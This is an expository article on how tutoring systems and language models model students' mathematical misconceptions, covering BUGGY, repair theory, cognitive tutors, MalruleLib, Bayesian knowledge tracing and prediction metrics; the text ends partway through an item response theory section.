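# Can language models model how students think and go wrong? Evidence from tutoring research

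## What it means to model a student

Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that set problems and give feedback, adapting both to the learner. Researchers have been building them since the late 1960s, chiefly for mathematics, physics and programming. To adapt, such a system needs a student model, which is some representation of what the learner knows and how they reason. It may be one number per skill, or a set of rules that works through problems the way the learner would. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become another candidate because they can write wrong solutions that sound like a child's. Researchers have begun to test whether anything in these models also corresponds to the child's reasoning.

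*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who writes 182 − 125 = 63 instead of 57. The pupil has avoided borrowing by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 5 − 2 = 3 in the ones, 8 − 2 = 6 in the tens and 1 − 1 = 0 in the hundreds.

A tutoring system that receives "63" must make several decisions. *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987), a review of the roughly twenty student-modelling systems that existed at the time, lists the common ones: whether to move the learner on to a new topic, when to interrupt with advice, which problem to set next (ideally one a little beyond the learner's present ability), and how to explain something using only ideas the learner already has. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) divides the work into an outer loop, which runs once per problem and picks the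 next one, and an inner loop, which runs once per step and gives hints and feedback.

These jobs need different amounts of information about the pupil. To choose the next problem, the software needs only a rough estimate, such as that the pupil is weak on borrowing and should get another borrowing problem. A hint needs more, because "Look again at the ones column" won't help a pupil who has already looked there, seen a 5 and a 2, and taken 2 from 5 as usual. To explain the error, the software needs to know the pupil's actual method so that it can show why it fails. Here, the top number has only two ones, so the pupil has to borrow a ten before taking five away.

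### What can lie behind a wrong answer

The answer 63 has more than one possible cause. The pupil may hold a misconception, a systematic wrong idea or procedure that produces predictable errors. Or the pupil may have made a slip, an error by someone who does have the skill, such as misreading 182 as 188 and then correctly subtracting 125 to get 63. Lack of knowledge is different from both. *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* (Chen et al., 2020) separates it from misconception by the remedy. A learner who lacks knowledge can learn the basics, whereas a learner with an attractive wrong idea often has to unlearn it first.

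Giving the pupil another problem will usually distinguish the misconception from the slip. On 325 − 74, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger answers 351, while a pupil who merely misread a digit last time will most likely answer 251. But on 187 − 125 both pupils answer 62, because no column needs borrowing and the faulty method gives the right answer. VanLehn describes diagnosis as problem solving in reverse, since it starts from the problem and the answer and has to recover the knowledge that produced the answer. Quite different states of knowledge can lead to the same answer, so a single "63" is seldom enough to identify which one the pupil has.

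To keep track of what a pupil can do, designers divide a subject into knowledge components, the skills and facts that problems require. For 182 − 125 these include the basic subtraction facts and the procedure for borrowing from the tens. Designers choose how finely to divide the subject. Pelánek's *Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, Logistic Models, and Beyond* gives the example of fractions, which could be a single component or be narrowed to adding fractions, or further to adding fractions with the same denominator. Finer components allow more precise models but leave fewer answers for estimating each one. In VanLehn's usage a knowledge component can also be incorrect, so the mistaken rule "take the smaller digit from the larger" can be one.

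Test writers also use misconceptions. A multiple-choice version of the problem might offer 57, 63, 67 and 307. The three wrong options, called distractors, each match a different error. A pupil who adds instead of subtracting gets 307. A pupil who borrows a ten for the ones column but forgets to take it away from the tens gets 67. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) includes that procedure among 101 mathematical misconceptions written as runnable code. If the software records only "wrong", it loses the difference between these pupils.

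### Three achievements

Someone who claims that a program models this pupil could mean three things, and they are not equally hard.

The least demanding way to model a student is to predict that a pupil will get 182 − 125 wrong. Software has long done this with statistical methods called knowledge tracing, which use a learner's past answers to estimate how likely the next one is to be right. These methods can work without the text of the question, using only an identifying number to look up how the pupil and others have done. A program can therefore predict errors well without containing any information about subtraction.

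Predicting "63" means predicting the specific mistake. For years researchers could hardly attempt this with the standard public data sets, which, according to *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026), recorded only question numbers and whether each answer was right. The paper's own data set includes what students wrote. One student was asked how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder would make at ¾ cup per batch, and answered 27 instead of 12. Even with students' written answers, a table of common wrong answers would predict 63 if most students who miss that question write 63, but the table would have no entry for a new problem.

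Representing the procedure means that the program contains, in some form, the rule "in each column, take the smaller digit from the larger", and that the rule drives its answers. We can test this by checking that the program gives 351 for 325 − 74, makes the same error when the subtraction sits inside a word problem, and still gets 187 − 125 right. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, require a student model for algebra to reproduce the error wherever the misconception applies and to solve correctly wherever it does not, with at least 90% accuracy on each count. The second requirement matters because a program that gets all subtraction wrong is a poor model of a pupil who only goes wrong when a column needs borrowing.

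A model of the procedure should also cover what would change it. Do and colleagues compare three comments that a teacher might make after a wrong answer. Targeted feedback addresses the pupil's error by explaining why the ones column needs a ten from the tens column. Misaligned feedback addresses some other plausible error, such as forgetting to reduce the tens digit after borrowing. Generic feedback just tells the pupil that the answer is wrong. They require a faithful simulation to change its answer to 57 after the targeted comment and mostly keep its mistake after the others. Some real children will find the error after a bare "try again", especially if it was a slip. But if a program switches to 57 after any comment, it is doubtful that the faulty rule was ever producing its answers.

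In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) work with simulated pupils that teachers can practise on, including a third-grader learning subtraction with borrowing. Each pupil has a written knowledge profile that describes what the pupil has mastered, which misconceptions the pupil holds and where the pupil's reasoning stops. The simulation has to stay consistent with that profile for a whole conversation, which is much harder than producing one wrong answer.

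### Why the particular mistake matters

The main evidence that anticipating a particular mistake helps comes from human teachers of science rather than mathematics. *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013), the first of two studies by Philip Sadler, Gerhard Sonnert and colleagues, covered 9,556 students of 181 American middle-school physical science teachers. Students and teachers answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also marked the wrong option they expected most students to choose.

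On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half of the students who answered wrongly chose the same distractor. *Understanding Misconceptions* (Sadler and Sonnert, 2016), a later account for teachers, gives the example of a candle that has burned away. Only 17% of students correctly answered that the wax had turned into invisible gases, while 59% (71% of those who answered wrongly) thought that it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. Teachers answered 82.5% of the 12 questions correctly but identified the most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. Students made moderate gains over the year when their teacher could do both, and low gains when the teacher knew only the science. On the eight questions without a dominant wrong answer, a teacher's knowledge of the science was enough for high gains. However, students who did badly on a few embedded reading and arithmetic questions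 made no significant gain on the misconception questions, whatever their teacher knew.

Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the design with 2,749 high-school biology students and 78 teachers. The students answered 29 questions at the start and end of the year. The researchers measured the strength of each misconception as the share of wrong answers that fell on the most common wrong answer. At a strength of 0.4, students whose teachers could predict the mistake did no better than students whose teachers knew only the right answer. From 0.45 upwards they did better, and for the strongest misconceptions they were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly.

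Neither study randomly assigned teachers to classes, so teachers who can predict mistakes may simply be better teachers. But general skill should help on every question, and these teachers' advantage over teachers who knew only the right answer appeared mainly on questions with a strong misconception. This suggests that general skill is not the full explanation. In biology, the average effect across all questions was small by the researchers' own standard. The teachers also predicted only the most common mistake among students in general, whereas a tutoring system would have to work out what a particular student was thinking. The studies don't show how much more that would help.

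### Language models, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The calculation depends on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further to give helpful and accurate answers, which seems at odds with imitating a student who makes mistakes, such as one who cannot borrow when subtracting.

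Prompting is one of two main ways to get a language model to act as a pupil or make predictions about one. It gives the model instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. A researcher might write, "You are a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger", or list a real pupil's past answers and ask whether the next one will be right. The prompt contains all the information about that pupil, and the model keeps its ability to subtract properly.

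Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. For the pupil who wrote 63, the examples would be many subtractions containing the smaller-from-larger error. Sonkar and colleagues did the equivalent in algebra with a version of Meta's Llama model. It learned a given misconception from 400 to 800 examples, though it became somewhat worse at correct algebra. So a fine-tuned model may behave like a pupil even when a prompted one does not.

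### Measuring a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out to be true. Suppose 100 pupils answer a question and 66 get it right. A program that always predicts "right" is 66% accurate, even though it uses no information about the pupils and misses all 34 who needed help. The accuracy from always predicting the more common outcome is called the majority baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without it.

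*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) used 64,000 real answers from an online learning platform, of which 66.5% were right. When prompted to predict whether each answer was right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 66.5% accurate, the same as always predicting "correct". In Worden and colleagues' test on their own data, always predicting "correct" scored only 51.3%, so 66.5% would have been a real improvement there.

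Accuracy can also hide useful information, because it reduces each probability to a yes or a no. Suppose a program gives five pupils these chances of solving 182 − 125: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The pupils at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 get it right and the other two get it wrong. If anything above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "right", three of the five predictions are correct, and the accuracy is 60%, the same as the majority baseline. Yet the program ranked the pupils in nearly the right order. There are six ways to pair a successful pupil with an unsuccessful one, and in five of them the successful pupil had the higher probability. The exception is the pair at 0.4 and 0.6.

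That fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that gives every pupil the same number also scores 0.5, because each pair is a tie and counts as half.

AUC doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are too high or too low. Pelánek notes in *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* that halving every prediction leaves AUC unchanged. The five pupils would then have chances of 0.45, 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, and the AUC would still be 0.83, but software that used those numbers would predict that all five would fail and might keep them all on borrowing problems. Pelánek therefore advises against relying on AUC alone when a system uses the probabilities themselves.

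Both measures, as used here, score only predictions of whether a student answers correctly. To score predictions of the exact mistake, researchers count how often the predicted answer matches the student's. This count also needs a baseline, because on the candle question, always predicting the melted wax would be correct for 71% of the students who went wrong. To test whether a program represents a student's procedure, researchers have to change the problem or the teacher's comment and see whether the program's answers change as the student's would.

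## The case for explicit models of student reasoning

The most direct way to build a program that passes such a test is to write the student's procedure into it. The program will then go wrong exactly where the student would, even on problems that no student has been recorded solving. For researchers who favour explicit models, modelling a student means writing down the procedure the student follows in a form that a computer can run.

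Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, prefer an explicit model of student reasoning to one made of numbers, such as an estimated chance that a pupil has a skill. They accept that numbers are often enough to pace a pupil through a textbook. But a fixed list of numbers covers only what its designer included, and it reveals little about how the pupil reasons. They also reject the idea that a learner is just an incomplete expert who has only some of the expert's rules. In their experience, pupils follow procedures remarkably well, but the procedures are often wrong.

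One of their cases was a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random. Whenever a column came to more than 9, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. In a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3191 instead of 4803. From the right, 5 + 8 is 13, so he wrote 1. Then 7 + 2 is 9, 9 + 8 is 17, so he wrote 1 again, and 2 + 1 is 3. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where 68 × 46 came out as 24, from the 4 of 48 and the 2 of 24.

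### BUGGY

Brown and Burton's program BUGGY, described in the 1977 report and in a journal article the next year, represents a skill as a network of small procedures that call one another. Subtraction calls a procedure for handling one column, which may call a procedure for borrowing, and so on down to actions too simple to divide, such as writing a digit. Addition and multiplication can share a procedure for carrying, so one fault can spoil both. Most procedures in the network have a correct version and two or three faulty ones. Swapping in a faulty version makes the whole network behave like a pupil with that fault, which Brown and Burton called a bug. Later researchers often use the term mal-rule for a misconception written as an explicit rule that a program can run.

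To diagnose a pupil, the program runs the network on the problems the pupil did, first with single bugs and then with combinations, and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers. In 1977 this took about two seconds of computing time for addition and subtraction.

BUGGY was also a game for teachers. The program simulates a pupil with a hidden bug, and the players set it problems until they think they know the bug. In one session the opening example was 17 + 5 = 13. The team tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and got 15 and 23. They decided that when a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of the total, so that 7 + 5 gave 12 and then 1 + 2 gave 3. This rule fits all three answers, but it predicts 51 for 21 + 39, and the simulated pupil answered 15. The team then tried a wider range of numbers and got 21 for 51 + 1707. All of these answers fit a pupil who adds up every digit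 in the problem. The team's early problems were too similar to the first example to distinguish the two procedures.

### Working out which bug a pupil has

The same difficulty arises with a single subtraction. Suppose a pupil answers 33 to 50 − 23, instead of 27. The appendix to *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes observed subtraction bugs, and two of them produce this answer. A pupil with the bug "smaller from larger" never borrows, so in the ones column they take 0 from 3 and write 3. A pupil with the bug "0 − N = N" borrows normally, except that when the top digit is zero they copy the bottom digit, which is also 3. Both pupils then take 2 from 5 and write 3 in the tens column.

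On 52 − 27 the two pupils part. Smaller from larger gives 35. The pupil with 0 − N = N has no zero to trip over, borrows correctly and answers 25. Working through some other bugs in the same catalogue gives this table:

| Procedure | 50 − 23 | 52 − 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27 | 25 |
| Smaller from larger | 33 | 35 |
| 0 − N = N | 33 | 25 |
| Writes 0 whenever a column needs borrowing | 30 | 30 |
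| 0 − N = 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Borrows but never reduces the next column | 37 | 35 |
| Same, but only when the top digit is 0 | 37 | 25 |

The second problem needs borrowing but has no zero on top, so it separates pupils who get all borrowing wrong from pupils who only have trouble with zeros. By itself, it can't separate pupils who subtract the smaller digit from the larger from pupils who borrow without reducing the next column, because both get 35. Together, the two problems give every row a different pair of answers.

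Two questions can't rule out a slip, since a pupil who answers 33 and then 25 might know how to subtract and have slipped on the first problem. Brown and VanLehn therefore accept that a bug exists only when it generates the answers to an entire test. Richard Burton automated the analysis in a successor program, DEBUGGY, and the group used both programs on the work of thousands of pupils.

VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, explains why this precision is useful. Describing a pupil as "weak on borrowing across a zero" predicts that the pupil will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. The bug "borrow across zero", in which the pupil skips the zero and borrows from the next digit along, also predicts the wrong answer, 98. If the pupil writes 98, that is much stronger evidence for the diagnosis than knowing only that the answer was wrong. The pupil in VanLehn's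 example also had a second bug, writing N for N − N, and it took both bugs to explain the whole test. Such combinations are common.

### Why pupils have these bugs

A catalogue of bugs doesn't explain where they come from. Brown and VanLehn, in *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, call their own catalogue ad hoc "by design", because they described the bugs in the most flexible language they could find. Repair theory is their attempt to explain why pupils have these bugs and not others.

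Brown and VanLehn propose that pupils improvise when they get stuck. A pupil who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure eventually reaches a step they can't do, called an impasse. A computer program would normally stop there, but the pupil patches the procedure and carries on. This patch is called a repair.

A pupil who never learned to borrow and is solving 50 − 23 has to take 3 from 0 in the ones column. The pupil might subtract the smaller digit from the larger and write 3, or reason that someone who has no apples and loses three still has none, and write 0. The pupil might also skip the column or abandon the problem. Brown and VanLehn had seen pupils do all four.

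Their program generates bugs by the same route. It deletes a rule from a correct subtraction procedure, runs what is left until it reaches an impasse, and tries every repair on a short list. The repairs are meant to be general problem-solving tricks, not specific to subtraction, such as skipping a step or using an operation from a similar situation. A set of checks then throws out repairs whose results would look wrong to the pupil, such as a gap in the middle of an answer. A good theory should generate every bug that pupils have and no "star-bugs", which are procedures so absurd that experts agree no pupil would ever use them.

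The program generated 33 procedures, of which 21 were known bugs, ten were procedures that nobody had seen, one was correct subtraction, and one was a star-bug, in which a pupil borrows perfectly, even across zeros, but only ever does the ones column. When the researchers first tested the theory in September 1979, only 16 of the 33 were known bugs, and several more turned up in pupils' work within three months. These confirmed predictions are better evidence for the theory than a good fit to bugs already on the list. However, the list by then had 89 bugs, and the theory generated less than a quarter of them.

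One of the bugs it missed was 0 − N = N. A pupil with this bug borrows correctly on 52 − 27, so the borrowing rule can't be missing, and 50 − 23 creates no impasse to repair. Brown and VanLehn suggest that the pupil once got stuck trying to borrow *from* a zero, realized that you can't take one from nothing, and wrongly concluded that you can't borrow *for* a zero either. They found nine extra trigger conditions of this kind that would raise the number of bugs generated to 43, but left them out because they had chosen them to fit the data, and a theory that allowed such additions could be made to fit any data.

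If their account is right, the two pupils who wrote 33 need different lessons. The pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger has to learn to borrow, whereas the pupil who thinks 0 − N = N can already borrow but has a wrong belief about zeros.

### Cognitive tutors and model tracing

BUGGY works from finished answers, whereas the cognitive tutors that John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began to build in the 1980s follow a pupil's work one step at a time. They built the first ones, for geometry proofs and LISP programming, to test Anderson's theory that people solve problems by applying many small if–then rules, called production rules. Algebra tutors for schools came later.

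Suppose the pupil has to solve 2x + 6 = 14. A simple tutor might contain these rules:

- If a number is added to the x term, subtract it from both sides. This gives 2x = 8.
- If the same number divides every term, divide both sides by it. This gives x + 3 = 7.
- Mal-rule: if a number is added to the x term, move it to the other side and keep its sign. This gives 2x = 20.

In model tracing, each time the pupil enters a line, the tutor applies every rule that fits the previous line and compares the results with what the pupil entered. If the pupil enters 2x = 8 or x + 3 = 7, a correct rule matches, so the tutor accepts the step and repeats the process from the new line. If the pupil enters 2x = 20, the mal-rule matches, and the tutor can show a message that an author wrote for that error. If the pupil enters 2x = 9, nothing matches, and the tutor can only mark the step wrong. The matched rules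 also show which skills the pupil used, and a statistical method called Bayesian knowledge tracing uses that record to estimate whether the pupil has mastered each skill.

A pupil's written steps make some diagnoses easier. Two bugs in the table give 35 for 52 − 27, but a pupil who borrows without reducing the tens column will usually write a small 1 beside the 2, while a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger has no reason to. For 50 − 23, though, both pupils who answer 33 write the same digits in the same order, so the tutor has to set another problem to tell them apart.

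By 1999, 75 American schools were using the Carnegie Mellon algebra tutor. In 2013 the US Institute of Education Sciences found six studies of the tutor and its curriculum that met the institute's standards. Five studies leaned towards higher mathematics achievement and one found a significant negative effect. These studies compare one whole course with another, so they can't show how much of any gain came from the tutor recognising particular mistakes.

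### Programs that learn the wrong procedure

Developers write a cognitive tutor's mal-rules by hand. A more ambitious kind of explicit model acquires its faults by learning, as a pupil does. VanLehn's program Sierra (1983) builds a procedure from a sequence of lessons made up of textbook-style worked examples. It was meant to produce the procedures that real pupils acquire, including their bugs, and VanLehn compared its output with data from several thousand pupils learning subtraction, fractions and simple equations.

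A bug from the subtraction catalogue shows how good lessons can produce a wrong procedure. Some pupils always borrow from the leftmost digit, whichever column needs the ten, so they answer 427 instead of 517 for 733 − 216. Brown and VanLehn point out that a pupil who has practised borrowing only on two-digit numbers has never seen this fail, because the leftmost digit in those problems is always the next one along.

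SimStudent, which Noboru Matsuda, William Cohen and Kenneth Koedinger developed at Carnegie Mellon, applies the same idea to algebra. A person demonstrates a step, and SimStudent generalises it into a production rule that specifies what to look at, when to act and what to do. It then tries the rule on new problems, and the person's corrections narrow or widen the rule's conditions. Its errors depend on which features it can recognise. If it recognises the number in front of x but ignores the sign, it can learn from 2x = 8 and 3x = 9 to divide by that number, and it will then divide both sides of −3x = 9 by 3. Its developers used it so that tutor authors would not have to write every rule, and also had students teach it.

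Researchers have often not checked whether such programs go wrong in the way children do. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, in which almost half of the studies did not formally validate the simulation.

### Do pupils keep the same bug?

A diagnosis is useful only if the pupil still has the bug when the tutor acts on it. VanLehn writes that pupils' bugs are unstable, appearing and disappearing over short periods, often with no teaching in between. Brown and VanLehn admit that their first reaction to data suggesting this was "shock and disbelief". They had assumed that children's bugs would persist as bugs in computer programs do.

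VanLehn describes a third-grader who switched bugs in the middle of a subtraction test. The child solved the first four problems correctly, including some with simple borrowing, but the next two required borrowing from a zero. On the fifth problem, the child crossed out the zero but did not reduce it, then continued. On the sixth, the child got stuck at the same point, gave up on borrowing, went back to the ones column and took the smaller digit from the larger. A program that had diagnosed the child from the fifth problem would have mispredicted the child's answer to the sixth.

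Repair theory can account for this. Both times, the child didn't know how to borrow from a zero, and only the patch changed. Brown and VanLehn distinguish pupils who keep a patch for the length of a test and then forget it, pupils who memorise it, and pupils who invent a new one each time. They had found examples of all three, including pupils with the same bug several months apart, but they call the evidence informal and don't report how common each kind of pupil is. The theory does limit the switching, since a bug should only turn into another bug that repairs the same impasse, whereas random errors would not be limited in this way.

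But this reply limits what an explicit model can predict. If the stable part is the incomplete procedure, a model of a pupil who never learned to borrow predicts only that the pupil will answer 50 − 23 with 33 or 30, or leave it blank. This is more informative than "wrong", but the model no longer predicts the exact answer, which VanLehn claimed as the advantage of bugs over a list of missing skills.

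A related objection is that mal-rules found in one school may not be much use in another. Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb (1990), in *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error*, tried to explain the algebra errors of pupils in different schools using mal-rules. They needed a great many, most of which occurred rarely, and the ones that explained the most errors differed from school to school. The theory that pupils learn bugs from their lessons could explain these differences. If pupils borrow from the leftmost digit because they have only practised on two-digit problems, for example, then schools that order their lessons differently should produce different bugs. But the designer of a tutoring system would still need to find out which bugs are common in each new school.

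### Does it help to know the bug?

Derek Sleeman and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of Diagnosis and Remediation with High School Algebra Students*, compared tutoring aimed at each student's particular error with showing the correct procedure again. Both groups did better than students who had no tutoring, but the targeted group did no better than the retaught group, which raises doubts about how much cataloguing mal-rules helps tutoring.

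Instability may explain part of it. If a student had dropped the bug between the diagnosis and the lesson, the targeted explanation addressed a mistake the student no longer made. Repair theory also suggests why reteaching should work. If a teacher persuades a pupil who can't borrow to stop subtracting the top digit from the bottom one, the pupil will still get stuck in the same place and may start writing zeros instead. Teaching the pupil to borrow removes the impasse, and with it all the repairs. On this view the tutor has to find the missing step, and the particular repair matters less.

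That argument works for the smaller-from-larger error but fails for 0 − N = N, where the pupil can already borrow. Going over 52 − 27 again would teach this pupil nothing new, so even a tutor that only reteaches needs to know which step to reteach. The tutor can find that out without a full model of the pupil's procedure, by noticing that the errors occur only in columns with a zero on top. Sadler's and Chen's studies of science teachers point the other way from Sleeman's result, but they concerned beliefs about how the world works, which may need arguing against in a way that a badly remembered algebra step does not.

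### The cost of writing it all down

Even a good catalogue takes a lot of work to build. Brown and colleagues note that a network can diagnose every misconception only if it contains everything a pupil could misunderstand. If it leaves out the step of copying down the problem, the program can never diagnose a pupil who writes 9s that later look like 7s. VanLehn cites studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers, each a small part of school mathematics. Cognitive tutors have taken hundreds of hours of design work for each hour of teaching. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues credit model-tracing systems with high fidelity and explanations that people can follow, but say they couldn't scale because every mal-rule had to be anticipated.

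Modeling student errors is even harder outside calculation. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a word problem in which Julia buys a packet of spoons, receives 5 more from her husband, uses 3 and has 12 left. The packet held 10 spoons, but the student answers 4. The student may have subtracted the other two numbers from 12 without thinking about the story, or may have read the 3 spoons as extra ones and correctly solved x + 5 + 3 = 12. A network of arithmetic procedures has no bug for misreading a story. Ikram and colleagues have a language model propose several lines of reasoning for each wrong answer, so nobody has to write the rules in advance.

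SimStudent reduces the cost by learning rules from demonstrations. Another way is to write the rules once and share them.

### MalruleLib

MalruleLib, the 2026 library of 101 runnable misconceptions, takes the second approach. Chen and colleagues collected the misconceptions from 67 publications on how people learn mathematics, and they cover topics from primary arithmetic to early high-school algebra. Each misconception has one program that generates problems, one that solves them correctly and one that solves them with the misconception, plus tests for the code. Both solvers write out their steps. For 408 − 384, the program that borrows without reducing the next digit writes 8 − 4 = 4, 10 − 8 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, giving 124 instead of 24. For a word problem about a shop that has 561 items and sells 526, the same program answers that 45 remain.

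The library has 498 problem templates, about five for each misconception, which can generate more than a million problems with the two solutions side by side. Old catalogues such as BUGGY's rarely offered this variety of wording. The variety matters because a pupil who believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b should make that mistake both with a bare formula and when asked for the straight-line distance to a point 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, which the pupil would give as 11 blocks. Chen and colleagues built the library mainly to test language models and to provide examples for training them.

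MalruleLib covers many topics, but in less depth. It has 16 misconceptions for all whole-number arithmetic, while Brown and VanLehn had 89 bugs for subtraction alone. Its generator also picks numbers sure to trigger the misconception, such as digits that force a borrow. This is sensible for producing errors, but the generated problems can't show whether a simulated pupil still subtracts correctly when no column needs borrowing, which was half of what Sonkar and colleagues asked of a student model.

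Chen and colleagues also describe misconceptions as "remarkably stable", which is hard to reconcile with VanLehn's account. In support they cite a finding that pupils' understanding of fractions in middle school predicts their mathematics achievement years later. This shows that weak understanding lasts, but not that a pupil applies the same wrong rule from one day to the next. A MalruleLib program always applies the same wrong rule, so it is a reasonable model of a pupil with a stable bug but a poor model of VanLehn's third-grader, who changed bugs between the fifth and sixth problems.

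## The case for tracing knowledge statistically

VanLehn's third-grader switched bugs from one problem to the next, but this matters much less if a program only has to choose the next problem, because the child needs more practice at borrowing from a zero whichever bug appears.

Researchers who trace knowledge statistically think a tutor can make most of its decisions, such as whether a pupil should move on and which problem to set, using a reliable forecast of the pupil's next answer. The software doesn't need a full theory of how the pupil reasons. A forecast is also easy to check, because the pupil soon answers the next problem, whereas nobody can directly observe the faulty reasoning behind a mistake. Forecasting needs no catalogue of errors either, so it works in any subject where someone can mark the answers. Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, describe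 the goal as models that "may not capture all cognitive processes, but are nevertheless useful".

In practice, even the cognitive tutors mostly traced knowledge statistically. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto write in *Modeling Student Knowledge* (2000) that their tutors generally don't try to diagnose misconceptions. The tutors choose problems using a running estimate of the chance that the student has learned each correct rule.

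### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed this estimate for a tutor that taught programming. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe an early version, and their fuller account of 1994 became the standard reference. They assume that a student has either learned a given skill or not, with nothing in between, and never forgets it. Four probabilities describe each skill, and the designers estimate them from the answers of earlier students:

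- **Initial knowledge (K):** the chance that the student knows the skill before the first problem.
- **Learning (T):** the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up while working on a problem.
- **Slip (S):** the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- **Guess (G):** the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill answers correctly anyway.

Let L be the current estimate that the student knows the skill, which starts at K. A right answer can come about in two ways. Either the student knows the skill and doesn't slip, or the student doesn't know it and guesses well. Adding the two gives the forecast:

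P(right) = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G

Once the student has answered, the program asks how much of the probability of that answer came from students who know the skill. This is Bayes' rule, which gives the method its name:

After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The student may also have learned something from the problem, so the program finishes by adding that chance:

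New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

Suppose that for borrowing, the probability of initial knowledge is 0.4, of learning 0.1, of a slip 0.1 and of a guess 0.2. Before the first problem, the chance of a right answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If the pupil answers correctly, the probability that they already knew how to borrow, L′, is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75. Adding the chance that they learned it on this problem gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

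The pupil gets the second problem wrong. The probability that the pupil can borrow but slipped is 0.775 × 0.1 = 0.0775, and the probability that the pupil can't borrow and got it wrong is 0.225 × 0.8 = 0.18. So L′ is 0.0775/0.2575, or about 0.30, and the learning step raises it to about 0.37. The probability that the third answer is right is then 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.2, or about 0.46.

The estimate drops from 0.775 to 0.37 because the wrong answer makes it more likely that the first right answer was a guess. The model doesn't allow for forgetting, so the drop doesn't mean that the pupil forgot how to borrow. The order of the answers also matters. A pupil who gets the first problem wrong and the second right ends at 0.53 instead of 0.37, because a recent success may reflect something just learned.

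The tutor stops setting problems on a skill when L reaches 0.95. With these numbers, two right answers in a row raise L to 0.945, just short of the threshold, and a third raises it to 0.99.

### Do the estimates hold up?

Corbett and Anderson first used the same four values for every programming rule. Predicted and actual accuracy correlated at 0.47 across 158 steps in the exercises. After they gave each rule its own values and revised some of the rules, the correlation was 0.71 in a study of 25 students.

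The estimates were also useful for deciding how much practice to set. Corbett and colleagues report a study in which 25 students kept practising until the estimate for every rule reached the threshold, and 56% of them scored at least 90% on the tests. Among 21 students who did only the 38 required problems, 24% scored that high. Part of this difference must come from more practice, because the first group did an average of 29 extra problems.

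But the model overestimated students' test scores. It predicted 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%. The gap seemed to arise because some students had learned rules that worked in the tutor but not elsewhere. Follow-up studies found no sign that low motivation or forgetting was responsible. The less factual knowledge of the subject a student had, the more the model overestimated their score.

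Corbett and Anderson give an example from the programming language Lisp, where a list can contain other lists. The early exercises use only simple lists, so a student can pick out the first item using the everyday idea of a list. The tutor records a success each time, although the student may not understand how Lisp lists work and may have trouble once they are nested. A program that tracks only right and wrong answers can't distinguish this student from one who understands. Explicit models are meant to catch this kind of error, which here also made the forecasts worse.

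Schools also used the method less strictly. Pupils had only two class periods a week with the mathematics tutor, so the designers capped the number of problems in each section. In the researchers' Pittsburgh high school, an average of 18% of pupils mastered every skill in a section, and the rest moved on when they reached the cap.

### Ability, difficulty and practice

Bayesian knowledge tracing in its original form takes no account of how hard a particular question is. If 52 − 27 and 5002 − 2347 both carry the label "borrowing", the forecast is the same for both. Item response theory, which dates from the 1950s, takes difficulty into account. It gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them:

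P(right) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. The chance is 0.73 if the student's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 0.27 if it is one unit below.

A fuller version adds the question's discrimination, a, which is how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones:

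P(right) = σ(a(θ − b))

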